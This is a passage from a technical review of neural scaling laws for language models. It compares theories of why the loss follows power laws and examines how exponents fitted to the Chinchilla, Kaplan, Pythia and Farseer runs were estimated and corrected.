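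In September, a follow-up located the bottleneck in attention instead, which also uses softmax, to divide its weight among earlier tokens. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) used a toy model with one softmax in the middle and one at the output. The loss fell as τ^(−1/3) whenever at least one of them had to learn a peaked distribution. In Pythia, the logits of some attention heads kept growing late in training, with exponents close to 1/3.

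This is useful evidence because it concerns a quantity inside the model that cannot be inferred from the loss curve. It would be stronger if the theory had predicted which heads would follow the law, because a large model has hundreds of heads and some might show roughly the right growth by chance.

### From width, depth and time to N, D and C

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, not counting embeddings. For a fixed N, the sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term, which means

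m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

Width and depth therefore grow in proportion at the best shape. N then grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3), so α_N = 1/3.

Liu and Gore estimate from the Chinchilla models that c_m is 381 and c_ℓ is 2.98, which makes the best ratio of width to depth about 64. A model with width 4,096 and 64 layers has about 13 billion parameters. Limited width adds 0.093 nats to its loss, and limited depth adds 0.047. Doubling both dimensions halves both contributions but takes eight times as many parameters. The exact shape matters little, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

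The reducible loss is then c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). Because the two exponents are equal, the best N and D for a given amount of compute C both grow as C^(1/2), in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues. Each term then falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about 32%.

The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, which Liu and Gore estimate at 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer, a separately designed family of models. Cubing makes this ratio sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. When they fit the Chinchilla data with N instead of width and depth, c_N is 14% higher and the ratio drops to about 24.

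### How much the fits prove

Liu and Gore's main fits set the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. The resulting curves closely match Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. Liu and Gore concede that the Pythia evidence is weaker for width and depth than for time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. They also left out the two smallest models, so they fitted three adjustable numbers to only six values.

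A good match with preset exponents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change in the fitted irreducible loss can offset much of an error in the exponent. The data term of the Chinchilla law has an exponent of 0.28. Between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, a term with an exponent of 1/3 can stay within 0.01 nats of it if the coefficient is larger and the irreducible loss is 0.07 higher. A difference of 0.01 nats is less than half a percent of the total loss, which is about the average error in the best fits. Liu and Gore's irreducible loss for the Chinchilla data is 1.76, which is 0.07 above the value of Hoffmann and colleagues. Liu and Gore's fit therefore shows that an exponent of 1/3 is compatible with the data, but it does not rule out 0.28.

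Fits with free exponents are a better test. Liu and Gore report such fits as supporting evidence, and the earlier depth study includes another, based on the Chinchilla data.

| Data | Width | Depth | Parameters (α_N) | Tokens (α_D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, without the 10 runs on the least data | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not fitted | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
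| Chinchilla, without the 40 runs with the highest loss | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, without the 80 runs with the highest loss | not separable | not separable | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All the values are near the predictions, although the fitting did not force them to be. A depth exponent of 3 looks very unlikely. But the two Chinchilla fits give values of α_D that differ by four times the stated error, even though they use mostly the same runs. The choice of which runs to leave out evidently matters more than the stated errors account for. If those errors were accurate, the 0.30 for α_D in one fit and the 0.30 for α_N in Farseer would both be about three standard errors from one-third.

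Liu and Gore's rule for leaving out runs is also a concern. They removed runs until the coefficients of the preset law had the smallest errors, which favours runs that obey that law. Removing some runs is sensible because the theory applies only to well-trained models. They removed only 10 of 245 runs for Chinchilla, but 80 of 404 for Farseer.

Even exact agreement on one-third would not show that the exponents are independent of the data. Developers trained all three families on broad collections of text, which probably have similar statistics, so a theory that derives the exponents from the data would also predict similar exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller values of α_D that Cagnetta and colleagues derived belong to an earlier stage of training, though those values also describe the whole loss, not just the reducible part. The toy models separate the effect of the network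 from that of the data, and their exponents mostly stay fixed.

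## Why different mechanisms produce the same power law

The theories that put the cause of scaling in the data disagree about what a network learns, but they reach the power law by the same calculation. List everything there is to learn in order of importance, where an item's importance is the amount by which learning it lowers the loss. Suppose that the k-th item has an importance proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that a network has learned the first n items and none of the rest. Its reducible loss is the total importance of the items it lacks:

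L − L∞ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α.

It only remains to say how n grows with the resource. If n is proportional to N, then α_N = α.

The modes of a spectrum and the quanta of Michaud and colleagues already come as ranked lists. Sharma and Kaplan's cells also form a ranked list if a network refines its approximation from coarse to fine. With cells of width s, the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Halving the width removes 15/16 of that error and adds a number of cells proportional to s^(−d), so each new cell removes an amount proportional to s^(4+d). The k-th cell has a width of about k^(−1/d), so its importance, meaning the error it removes, is proportional to k^(−(1+4/d)). The same sum then gives α_N = 4/d.

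| | Cells | Modes | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of an item | Squared error that one more cell removes | Variance along one pattern | Share of tokens that one skill improves |
| Importance of the k-th item | k^(−(1+4/d)) | k^(−(1+α)) | k^(−(1+α)) |
| Hidden quantity | Intrinsic dimension | Slope of the spectrum | Slope of the use frequencies |
| Value that gives α_N = 0.34 | d = 12 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
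| Value that gives α_N = 0.076 | d = 53 | 1.076 | 1.076 |

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory has the same structure, with distance in the text as the rank. The k-th token back reduces uncertainty about the next token by an amount proportional to k^(−(1+γ)), and the prediction horizon replaces n.

Researchers cannot determine the hidden quantities from a loss curve alone. A slope of 0.34 could mean that the data have 12 dimensions, or that either their spectrum or the use frequencies fall as k^(−1.34). If the next dataset gives a slope of 0.2, the estimates change to 20 dimensions or a decay exponent of 1.2. All three theories can fit both results, so ruling any of them out requires measuring its hidden quantity separately.

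### Sudden and gradual learning give the same slope

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, turn the shared calculation into a general framework. They call the items patterns, and the rank n that separates learned from unlearned patterns the effective frontier. Each resource moves the frontier at its own rate:

- With limited parameters, n grows as N^g, where g is at most 1 and measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. This gives α_N = gα.
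- With limited data, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), as in the quanta theory, which gives α_D = α/(1+α).
- With limited training steps, a pattern of frequency p takes a time proportional to p^(−b), which gives α_S = α/((1+α)b).

Zou and colleagues write γ for g and β for b, and their α equals this report's 1 + α. Michaud and colleagues' formulas are the case where g and b both equal 1. Letting g vary makes the framework more general but harder to refute. At α_N = 0.34, the framework predicts an α_D of 0.25 if g is 1 and 0.40 if g is 0.5.

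The average loss also conceals how a network learns each item. Suppose that the remaining error on a pattern is a decreasing function h of the product of training time and p^b. Zou and colleagues prove that the shape of h affects only the coefficient of the power law, provided that h falls fast enough. For example, when α = 0.5 and b = 1, the exponent is 1/3 whether the network learns each pattern in one jump when the product reaches 1 or the error on each pattern decays exponentially. The coefficient is about 12% higher with jumps. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore not evidence for or against learning in jumps.

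This result also gets around a flaw in the framework's main theorem, which requires the boundary between learned and unlearned patterns to become sharp relative to n. Random sampling doesn't produce such a boundary. At α = 0.5, patterns with a 10% to 90% chance of being absent from the sample cover an eightfold range of ranks, however large D is. The exponent is still correct because this band keeps its shape as it shifts with D.

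Zou and colleagues trained small networks to copy 1,000 tokens whose frequencies followed a power law. For all five frequency slopes they tried, the measured α_D was within 0.03 of the prediction. This checks the arithmetic more than the theory, because learning one token in this task doesn't help the network learn another. The results for training steps fit the theory less well. The value of b needed to match the measured slopes rose from 1.65 to 2.49 as the frequencies became steeper. Zou and colleagues regard this as consistent with a constant of about 2, but the difference between 1.65 and 2.49 changes the predicted exponent by half.

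They also try to reconcile the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes. If the scarcest resource determines the loss, the best allocation of compute balances parameters against steps when data are plentiful, and parameters against data when data are scarce. With plentiful data, the number of parameters N should grow with compute C as C^(α_S/(α_N + α_S)). The exponents that Kaplan's group measured, 0.076 for parameters and 0.76 for steps, would make this C^0.91, but the group reported C^0.73. The formula doesn't account for the group's increasing the batch size with compute, so at best the explanation gets the direction of the difference between the recipes right.

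### From one manifold to many clusters

Deriving one power law from another doesn't explain why such different kinds of data have power-law structure at all. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) proposes an explanation based on percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies randomly connected clusters.

Brill models the possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both. Two similar chess positions might be connected, but a chess position and a request for a sonnet would not be. Brill argues that the input format of a general-purpose learner has no built-in relation to the structure of the world, so one can treat the connections as random, each present with probability p.

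The value of p determines which theory applies. When p is well above a critical threshold, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and the task is to approximate a single function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the threshold, the data form separate clusters of all sizes. Each cluster needs its own function, and Brill identifies these functions with Michaud and colleagues' quanta. If the grid has at least six dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), and every large cluster is a fractal with an intrinsic dimension of 4, regardless of the grid's other details.

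Even at the threshold, the network must still approximate a smooth function within each cluster. The error there falls with exponent c/d, where c is 2 for a method that predicts constant values and 4 for one that fits sloping planes. Brill calculates the loss when a network divides its capacity among the clusters in the best way. Apart from logarithmic factors, the results amount to

α_N = min(α, c/d) and α_D = min(α/(1+α), c/d).

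If the functions are easy to fit, the loss depends on how many clusters the network has reached, and the exponents are those of the quanta theory. If they are hard to fit, the exponents are those of the manifold theory, even though the data still consist of separate clusters. The slower process sets the exponent in both cases, as it does in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, min(δ, γ/(2β)). The same is true of Zou and colleagues' framework if the error on each pattern falls too slowly to meet their condition on h.

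Brill derives α = 1, which would leave no hidden quantity to adjust. But the derivation treats a cluster's rank as proportional to the share of data points in clusters of at least its size s, which falls as s^(−1/2). Rank is the number of clusters of at least that size, which falls as s^(−3/2). The size of the k-th largest cluster therefore falls only as k^(−2/3), and the tail sum no longer converges. Most data points would lie in tiny clusters, and learning the largest clusters first would not produce the predicted power law. The formulas with the minimum hold for any positive α, but percolation would no longer explain where α comes from.

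Brill's simulations could not have revealed this problem, because they covered only the manifold regime and its boundary, not the regime in which the number of clusters sets the exponent. They used c = 2 and d = 4, so c/d was 0.5, which is below α and equal to α/(1+α). Brill grew each cluster outward from a starting point, which produces large clusters more often than counting all the clusters on a grid would. The learner was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest known example, and it was given each point's cluster. The loss over 50 random datasets matched the predictions well after Brill fitted a separate scale factor for every cluster.

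Brill's model fixes α, but it can still fit a range of exponents measured in language models. Brill predicts an α_D of 0.5 and takes the lower Chinchilla value to mean that language models could still use data more efficiently. If 0.5 is an upper limit, any smaller exponent is compatible with the model. The predicted α_N is 1 if a network's effective capacity is proportional to its parameter count and 0.39 if capacity grows with the width of the Chinchilla models, and Brill does not choose between the two.

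Later work has used the model to study representations instead of exponents. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) studies the geometry of the data. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) divide each cluster into a hierarchy of smaller groups and give each group a random value. The correct answer for a data point depends on the values of all the groups that contain it. Brill and Carlson trained networks to predict the answers and found that a linear readout could recover the group values more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. A network can therefore represent both a cluster and the structure inside it. They did not measure how the loss changed with scale.

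### Power laws without a tail

In all these theories, the loss comes from items that a network has not learned, or has learned too coarsely. Liu and Gore favour mechanisms in which no item is missing and the loss comes from imperfections such as interference between features.

The difference between the two mechanisms is clearest when all items are equally important. If a network can learn n of K equally important items, the unlearned share is 1 − n/K, which falls linearly to zero and is not a power law. If a network instead represents K equally important features in m dimensions, with m much smaller than K, the interference between them still follows a power law, falling as 1/m.

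Fixed exponents are easier to refute than adjustable ones, but Liu and Gore also allow both kinds of theory to be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data, as it does in linear and kernel models. Once the outputs are peaked, the one-third law applies. Researchers can test this by recording how peaked the outputs are, so that they can't simply attribute any exponent that doesn't fit to the early stage. Two different texts should give different exponents while the outputs are flat and the same exponent once they are peaked.

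### Three questions behind one curve

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why the loss follows a power law, what determines the exponent, and what a network learns as it grows. A theory can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, Maloney and colleagues' random feature model produces a power law, but its exponent can differ from that of a network that learns its features.

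The answers can also come from different theories. A language model might learn discrete skills, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, but store them in overlapping directions, so that interference between them sets the exponent in width. Sudden drops in the loss on single tokens would then be evidence that the model learns discrete skills, but not that how often those skills are used determines α_N. An α_N of exactly one-third would also be little evidence about whether the model's knowledge is made up of discrete skills.

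Michaud has appealed to "strong inference", a standard the physicist John Platt named in 1964. Researchers should list alternative hypotheses, find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with those that remain, rather than collect support for a single hypothesis. Michaud admits that no clean experiment could falsify his own hypothesis, which still lacks a precise definition of a quantum.

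Researchers can still make progress with Platt's method by comparing theories on several predictions at once, since adjusting a theory to pass one test may make it fail another. The five available tests examine the relation between α_N and α_D, how the exponents change with different data, the shape of the loss curve for single tokens, where the power law bends, and the number of features in larger models.

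No single test separates all the theories. Havrilla and Liao's formulas for smooth functions, α_N = 2/d and α_D = 2/(2 + d), satisfy α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), the same relation that the quanta theory predicts. Exponents that stayed the same on very different data would favour Liu and Gore's theory, but percolation theory also predicts constant exponents near its threshold, because of properties of the data. Brill also expects networks to learn many clusters gradually and in parallel, so smooth curves for single tokens would not rule out separate subtasks.

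In the table, some entries are published predictions and others are what the mechanism implies in its simplest form.

| Theory | α_N and α_D | Different data | Loss on one token | Where the power law bends | Larger models have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function | Equal, or α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), depending on the derivation | Exponents change with d | Falls gradually | At the finest detail in the data | Finer distinctions, nearly the same dimension |
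| Spectrum, fixed features | Equal | Exponents change with the spectrum | Falls gradually, for many tokens at once | At the end of the spectrum | More modes, in proportion to N |
| Discrete skills | α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N) | Exponents change with use frequencies | Drops suddenly if the token needs one skill | Where use frequencies leave the power law | More skills, in proportion to N |
| Percolation at the threshold | α_D = 1/2; α_N depends on how capacity grows with N | Exponents stay the same | Mostly falls gradually | Where the slower process takes over | More clusters, and finer detail in each |
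| Longer context | α_D = γ/(2β); no prediction for α_N | α_D changes with γ and β | Falls when more text brings a useful earlier word within the horizon | Where correlations change slope, or at the context limit | No prediction |
| Fixed exponents | Both 1/3 | Only coefficients change | Falls gradually | Before outputs are peaked, or when width nears the number of features | The same features, with less interference |

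## How accurately scaling exponents can be measured

Published exponents for the same models can differ by more than the rival theories' predictions do. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues fitted an α_N of 0.083, while Liu and Gore got a close match with exponents that amount to one-third. They used different formulas on much the same losses. Because the choice of formula can change an exponent this much, comparing a fitted exponent with a theory's prediction neither confirms nor refutes the theory unless there is an independent reason to prefer one fit.

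### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Suppose the reducible loss halves each time a model becomes eight times larger, so the true α_N is one-third. The total loss also depends on how predictable the text is.

| Relative model size | Reducible loss | Whole loss if L∞ = 2 | Whole loss if L∞ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

On log-log axes, a line from the first whole loss to the last has a slope of 0.10 if L∞ is 2 and 0.15 if L∞ is 1. Neither is close to 0.33, and two texts with the same exponent appear to have different ones. At any point, the slope of the whole loss is

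α_N · (L − L∞)/L,

so it shrinks as the loss approaches its limit. The curvature is easy to miss, because in the example with L∞ = 2 the line is only 5% off at the middle point.

When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six Pythia models with a constant for the irreducible loss, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell by almost a factor of ten. Some of the drop in error is automatic, since the constant is a third adjustable parameter in a fit to six points.

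The exponent is still uncertain when the fit includes the constant L∞, because L∞ has to be estimated from the same curve. In the example, taking L∞ to be 2.1 instead of 2 would give a slope of 0.41 between the last two points. A small error in L∞ changes the slope more as the loss gets closer to L∞.

### The Chinchilla exponents

*Chinchilla Scaling* re-estimated Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.34 for α_N and 0.28 for α_D, using 245 of their runs reconstructed from a published figure. Each model's size and compute were read from the position of its point, and its loss was read from the point's colour to a precision of about 0.01. The refit left out five runs with very little data per parameter and unusually high losses. It gave 0.348 for α_N and 0.366 for α_D, each with a standard error of 0.02, and raised the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82.

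Most of the difference comes from a mistake in the original optimisation. A program adjusted the five numbers in the formula to reduce the misfit and stopped once further improvement looked negligible. Hoffmann's group had averaged the misfit over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. Rounding α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, raising the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

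The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but they had just over 400. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting to resampled data, but those fits also stopped early and hardly moved from their starting values.

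The corrected law implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their published formula implies about 70. The more important change for theorists is that α_D is no longer smaller than α_N, although the quanta theory requires it to be. But the new value of α_D is not secure either. Restoring the five excluded runs, 2% of the total, raises it to 0.45, a change of four times its stated standard error, while α_N stays at 0.345.

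### Which parameters count

The number of parameters is also ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to count the Chinchilla models' parameters, giving totals that differ by up to 15%. The choice hardly affected the exponents, because an error of the same percentage in every model's count changes only the coefficient A.

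Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model is more harmful. If the true count is N and the recorded count is N + c, the measured slope at that size is

α_N · (N + c)/N.

When c is 40 million, the slope nearly doubles for a model with 42 million parameters, the smallest in the Chinchilla set, but barely changes for one with 16 billion. A single exponent fitted to the whole range falls between the slopes at either end. When Schaeffer and colleagues increased c from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α_N rose from 0.20 to 0.48.

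Embedding parameters have a similar effect because they make up a large share of a small model and very little of a large one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimated that they account for half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, but less than 5% when it has a billion. They then generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla law for models in Kaplan's size range and analysed them without counting the embedding parameters. The best model size appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's C^0.73, although it grows roughly as C^0.5 in the law that generated the curves. Under Kaplan's way of counting, the relation between the best model size and compute is not a power law, though it resembles one over a limited range.

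A theory that predicts α_N has to specify which parameters N includes. Liu and Gore's count of 12m²ℓ leaves out the embeddings, whereas the Chinchilla counts include them. The difference matters little above a billion parameters, but many of the models in these fits are smaller.

### How well each model was trained

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and measured how the best model size grows with compute. If the Chinchilla formula holds, the exponent of this growth is α_D/(α_N + α_D), so it depends only on the ratio of the scaling exponents α_N and α_D.

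| Setup | Exponent of the best model size in compute |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each planned run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

These results are for one collection of web text, and a second collection gave similar results. Taken at face value, 0.84 would mean that α_D is five times α_N, and 0.50 would mean that they are equal.

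The warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models looked worse than they were. The schedule for lowering the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the disagreement, reduced the loss considerably but made little difference to the exponent.

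Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement with transformers that had only two layers and read 100 tokens at a time. With embedding parameters included, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. Without them, the exponents were 0.74 for model size and 0.39 for data, compared with Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27. Compute is proportional to model size times data, so the two exponents should add up to 1, but 0.74 and 0.39 add up to 1.13, which suggests errors of around 0.1.

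The same group found what they call preliminary evidence that α_N depends on the parameterization, the rules by which initial weights and learning rates change with a network's width. The average α_N was about 0.35 with the standard rules and 0.50 with maximal update parameterization, which is meant to let features change equally fast at every width. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the parameterization may not be the only cause.

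These results raise a problem for every theory of α_N. The loss in a scaling law is supposed to be the lowest that a network of a given size can reach, but experimenters only know the lowest loss they found. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that small models often miss this minimum because they are hard to train rather than because they are too small to represent a better solution. If so, perfect tuning at every size might change the power law in N or remove it.

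### One formula, separate curves or no formula

The Chinchilla formula describes all runs with five fitted parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with two flexible regression methods, a small neural network and a kernel method, neither of which assumes a power law. They fitted all three to 80% of the Chinchilla runs and tested them on the rest. The flexible methods had little more than half the formula's mean squared error. On one of the team's own sets of runs, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times that of the flexible methods.

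They also fitted a separate curve, L∞ + B·D^(−α_D), to the models of each size. This reduced the mean squared error from 0.00048 to 0.00008, or the typical error from about 0.022 to 0.009 nats. The remaining error is roughly the precision of the reconstructed losses, so there is little left to explain. But the separate curves have many more fitted constants, and their α_D ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41. Either α_D really varies with model size, or each curve has too few points to determine it.

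Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with a neural network to find the best division of compute. This makes sense for planning a training run, but the network doesn't provide an exponent to compare with a theory. It is more useful to theorists for measuring how much structure a proposed formula misses.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identify some of that structure. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. They compared neighbouring runs and found that the benefit grows with the amount of data. To allow for this, they add one exponent:

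L = L∞ + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^(−ak), so α_N is ak, and likewise α_D is bk. Multiplying the fitted values of a and b by the fitted k gives scaling exponents very different from those the additive formula gives on the same runs.

| Runs | Formula | α_N | α_D | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
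| Farseer | Coupled | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues' own | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Videau and colleagues' own | Coupled | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

The coupled formula also predicts better, with an average error of 0.47% on Farseer models larger than any used in the fit, compared with 1.48% for the additive formula. Even so, an irreducible loss of 0.03 would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, which is implausible. Videau and colleagues do not believe it either, and explain that a fit can substitute a slowly falling term for a constant, or the reverse, and that none of the runs is large enough to distinguish them.

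Liu and Gore's law is also additive, so an interaction between model size and data is evidence against it. But the interaction was weak in the original Chinchilla data, and the two formulas were about equally accurate there. Videau and colleagues also warn that poorly tuned training settings can change how strong the interaction appears.

### Curves that resemble a power law

To check that their losses follow a power law, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted an exponential, a + b·e^(−cx), where x is N or D. For two-layer transformers trained on ordinary text, the power law's error was smaller than the exponential's, by a factor of about 11 for N and 53 for D.

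This test is fairly easy to pass. An exponential falls almost entirely within a hundredfold range of x, from 90% of its initial value at x = 0.1/c to less than 0.01% at x = 10/c. Almost any curve that falls slowly over several orders of magnitude would fit better than an exponential.

A broken power law, whose exponent changes at some point, is harder to rule out. In the earlier example with L∞ = 2, a broken power law with no irreducible loss and slopes of 0.12 and 0.07 on log-log axes passes through all three points. Between those points, it never differs from the original curve by more than about 0.05 nats. For a model eight times larger than the last, the original curve predicts a loss of 2.20 and the broken power law predicts 2.06, so an experimenter would have to train that model to find out which is right.

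A finite list of skills can be even harder to detect. With K skills, as in the parity task, the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α). The second term is constant, so a fit with a free L∞ absorbs it, giving the right exponent but underestimating the irreducible loss. Nothing in the curve shows that the list is finite until the network has learned nearly all the skills.

Confidence intervals do not usually cover such alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues computed theirs by randomly flipping the signs of the fit's errors and refitting up to 4,000 times. These intervals show how much noise could move the exponent if the formula is correct. They also found that the fitted values depend noticeably on the range of sizes included in the fit, but their intervals do not account for this.

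Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how many different curves fit the same runs about equally well. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the smallest misfit any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit. On four published sets of runs, the standard Chinchilla procedure's misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum. They then searched for curves that fit at least as well as the standard result and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

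Better optimisation reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it. In an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75.

### The precision that the theories require

Distinguishing Liu and Gore's exponent of one-third from 0.30 requires a standard error of about 0.015. Uncertainty in the irreducible loss, L∞, limits this precision. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the size term for a model with 16 billion parameters is only 0.14 nats, and the standard error of L∞ is 0.03 nats. An error of 0.03 nats in L∞ changes the apparent slope there by about a fifth. Keeping the change to 5% would require knowing L∞ to within 0.007 nats.

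The quanta theory predicts that α_D is smaller than α_N by α_N²/(1 + α_N). If α_N is 0.34, the gap is 0.09, which is about three times the standard error of the difference in the Chinchilla refit, assuming the two errors are independent. If α_N is 0.076, Kaplan's value for the whole loss, the gap is 0.005, which is too small for any existing experiment to detect. The prediction can therefore be tested only on the reducible loss, where the estimate of L∞ matters most.

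For tests of the smooth-function theory, the choice of formula causes more error than noise does. Fitting the Farseer runs gives an α_N of 0.13 with the coupled formula and 0.27 with the additive one. Liu and Gore's additive fit to fewer of the runs gives 0.30. Under the rule α_N = 4/d, these exponents would imply a dimension between 13 and 31.

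## How the parameter exponent relates to the data exponent

Most theories that attribute the exponents to the data leave one number free, such as a dimension or the slope of a spectrum. If that number determines both α_N and α_D, researchers can measure one exponent to predict the other, and test the prediction without measuring any property of the data. But the predicted relation depends on how noisy the data are, how long the network trains, and what it learns.

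### Equal exponents

Bahri and colleagues derive equal exponents from a symmetry between examples and parameters. Suppose a very large network fits D examples exactly. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Now suppose data are unlimited but the network has only N parameters. It should do about as well as a smooth function drawn through N data points spaced N^(−1/d) apart. The spacing shrinks with N at the same rate as it does with D, so α_N = α_D.

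The symmetry between features and data is exact for kernel methods. Swapping the random features with the training points turns the formula for the loss with limited features and unlimited data into the formula for limited data and unlimited features.

Liu and Gore also predict equal exponents, but in their theory the equality is a coincidence. Their α_D of one-third comes from softmax. Their α_N comes from a loss that falls as 1/width, and it is one-third only because N grows as the cube of the width when width and depth grow in proportion. If only the width grows, N (without embeddings) grows as its square, and α_N is one-half.

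### A smaller exponent for data

In the quanta theory, every skill takes up the same number of parameters, but the k-th skill needs about 1/p_k examples, a number that grows with k. This gives α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N).

The modes of a spectrum can produce the same relation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, analysed a linear model that reads each example once. When the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(1+α)), they proved that the reducible loss is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

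N^(−α) + D^(−α/(1+α)).

In the paper's notation, M is the number of parameters, N is the amount of data and a is 1 + α. Although nothing in this model is discrete, the k-th mode takes about k^(1+α) steps to learn, just as the k-th skill does. In simulations with α = 0.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for parameters and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. With α = 1, they were 1.07 and 0.49, against predictions of 1 and 0.5.

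Noise has the same effect even if a network trains to convergence. Suppose a network divides the data into n cells and estimates one value in each from D/n examples. If the labels are noisy, each estimate has a squared error of about n/D. The coarseness of the cells adds an error of n^(−α). The sum is smallest when n^(1+α) is proportional to D, which again gives α_D = α/(1+α). Bahri and colleagues don't get this result because they assume the labels are exact. Text is noisy because the next token is one draw from many plausible continuations. Noise is also why Havrilla and Liao's formulas for smooth functions satisfy the quanta relation.

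Repeating the data does not necessarily restore equality between the two exponents. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses a solvable linear model trained for K passes over D examples. At first the loss depends only on the product K·D, so a repeated example is worth as much as a fresh one. Eventually, further passes stop helping, and the exponent in D is still α/(1+α), apart from logarithmic factors. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) finds that reuse improves on a single pass in some settings where data are scarce.

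Feature learning can change which exponent is larger. In the solvable model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, it raises the exponent for training steps from α/(1+α) to 2α/(1+2α) and leaves the parameter exponent α_N equal to α. With α = 0.34, the step exponent rises from 0.25, which is below α_N, to 0.40, which is above it.

An α_D well below α_N would therefore fit any of the explanations based on cells, modes or skills. Equal exponents in language models would count against the simplest version of each.

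### Measured pairs

The quanta formula predicts α_D from α_N as follows.

| Experiment | Measured α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.076/1.076 = 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.34/1.34 = 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.35 | 0.35/1.35 = 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Two-layer transformers on web text (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.35/1.35 = 0.26 | 0.51 |
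| Two-layer transformers on bigram text (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98/1.98 = 0.49 | 0.55 |

In three of the five rows α_D is larger than α_N, which the formula never allows.

Fitting the whole loss instead of the reducible part shrinks both of Kaplan's exponents by the same factor at any given loss, so it cannot explain why they are in the wrong order. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) points out that Kaplan's joint fit gives an even larger α_D of 0.103. A better explanation is that Kaplan's group did not count embedding parameters, which lowers α_N.

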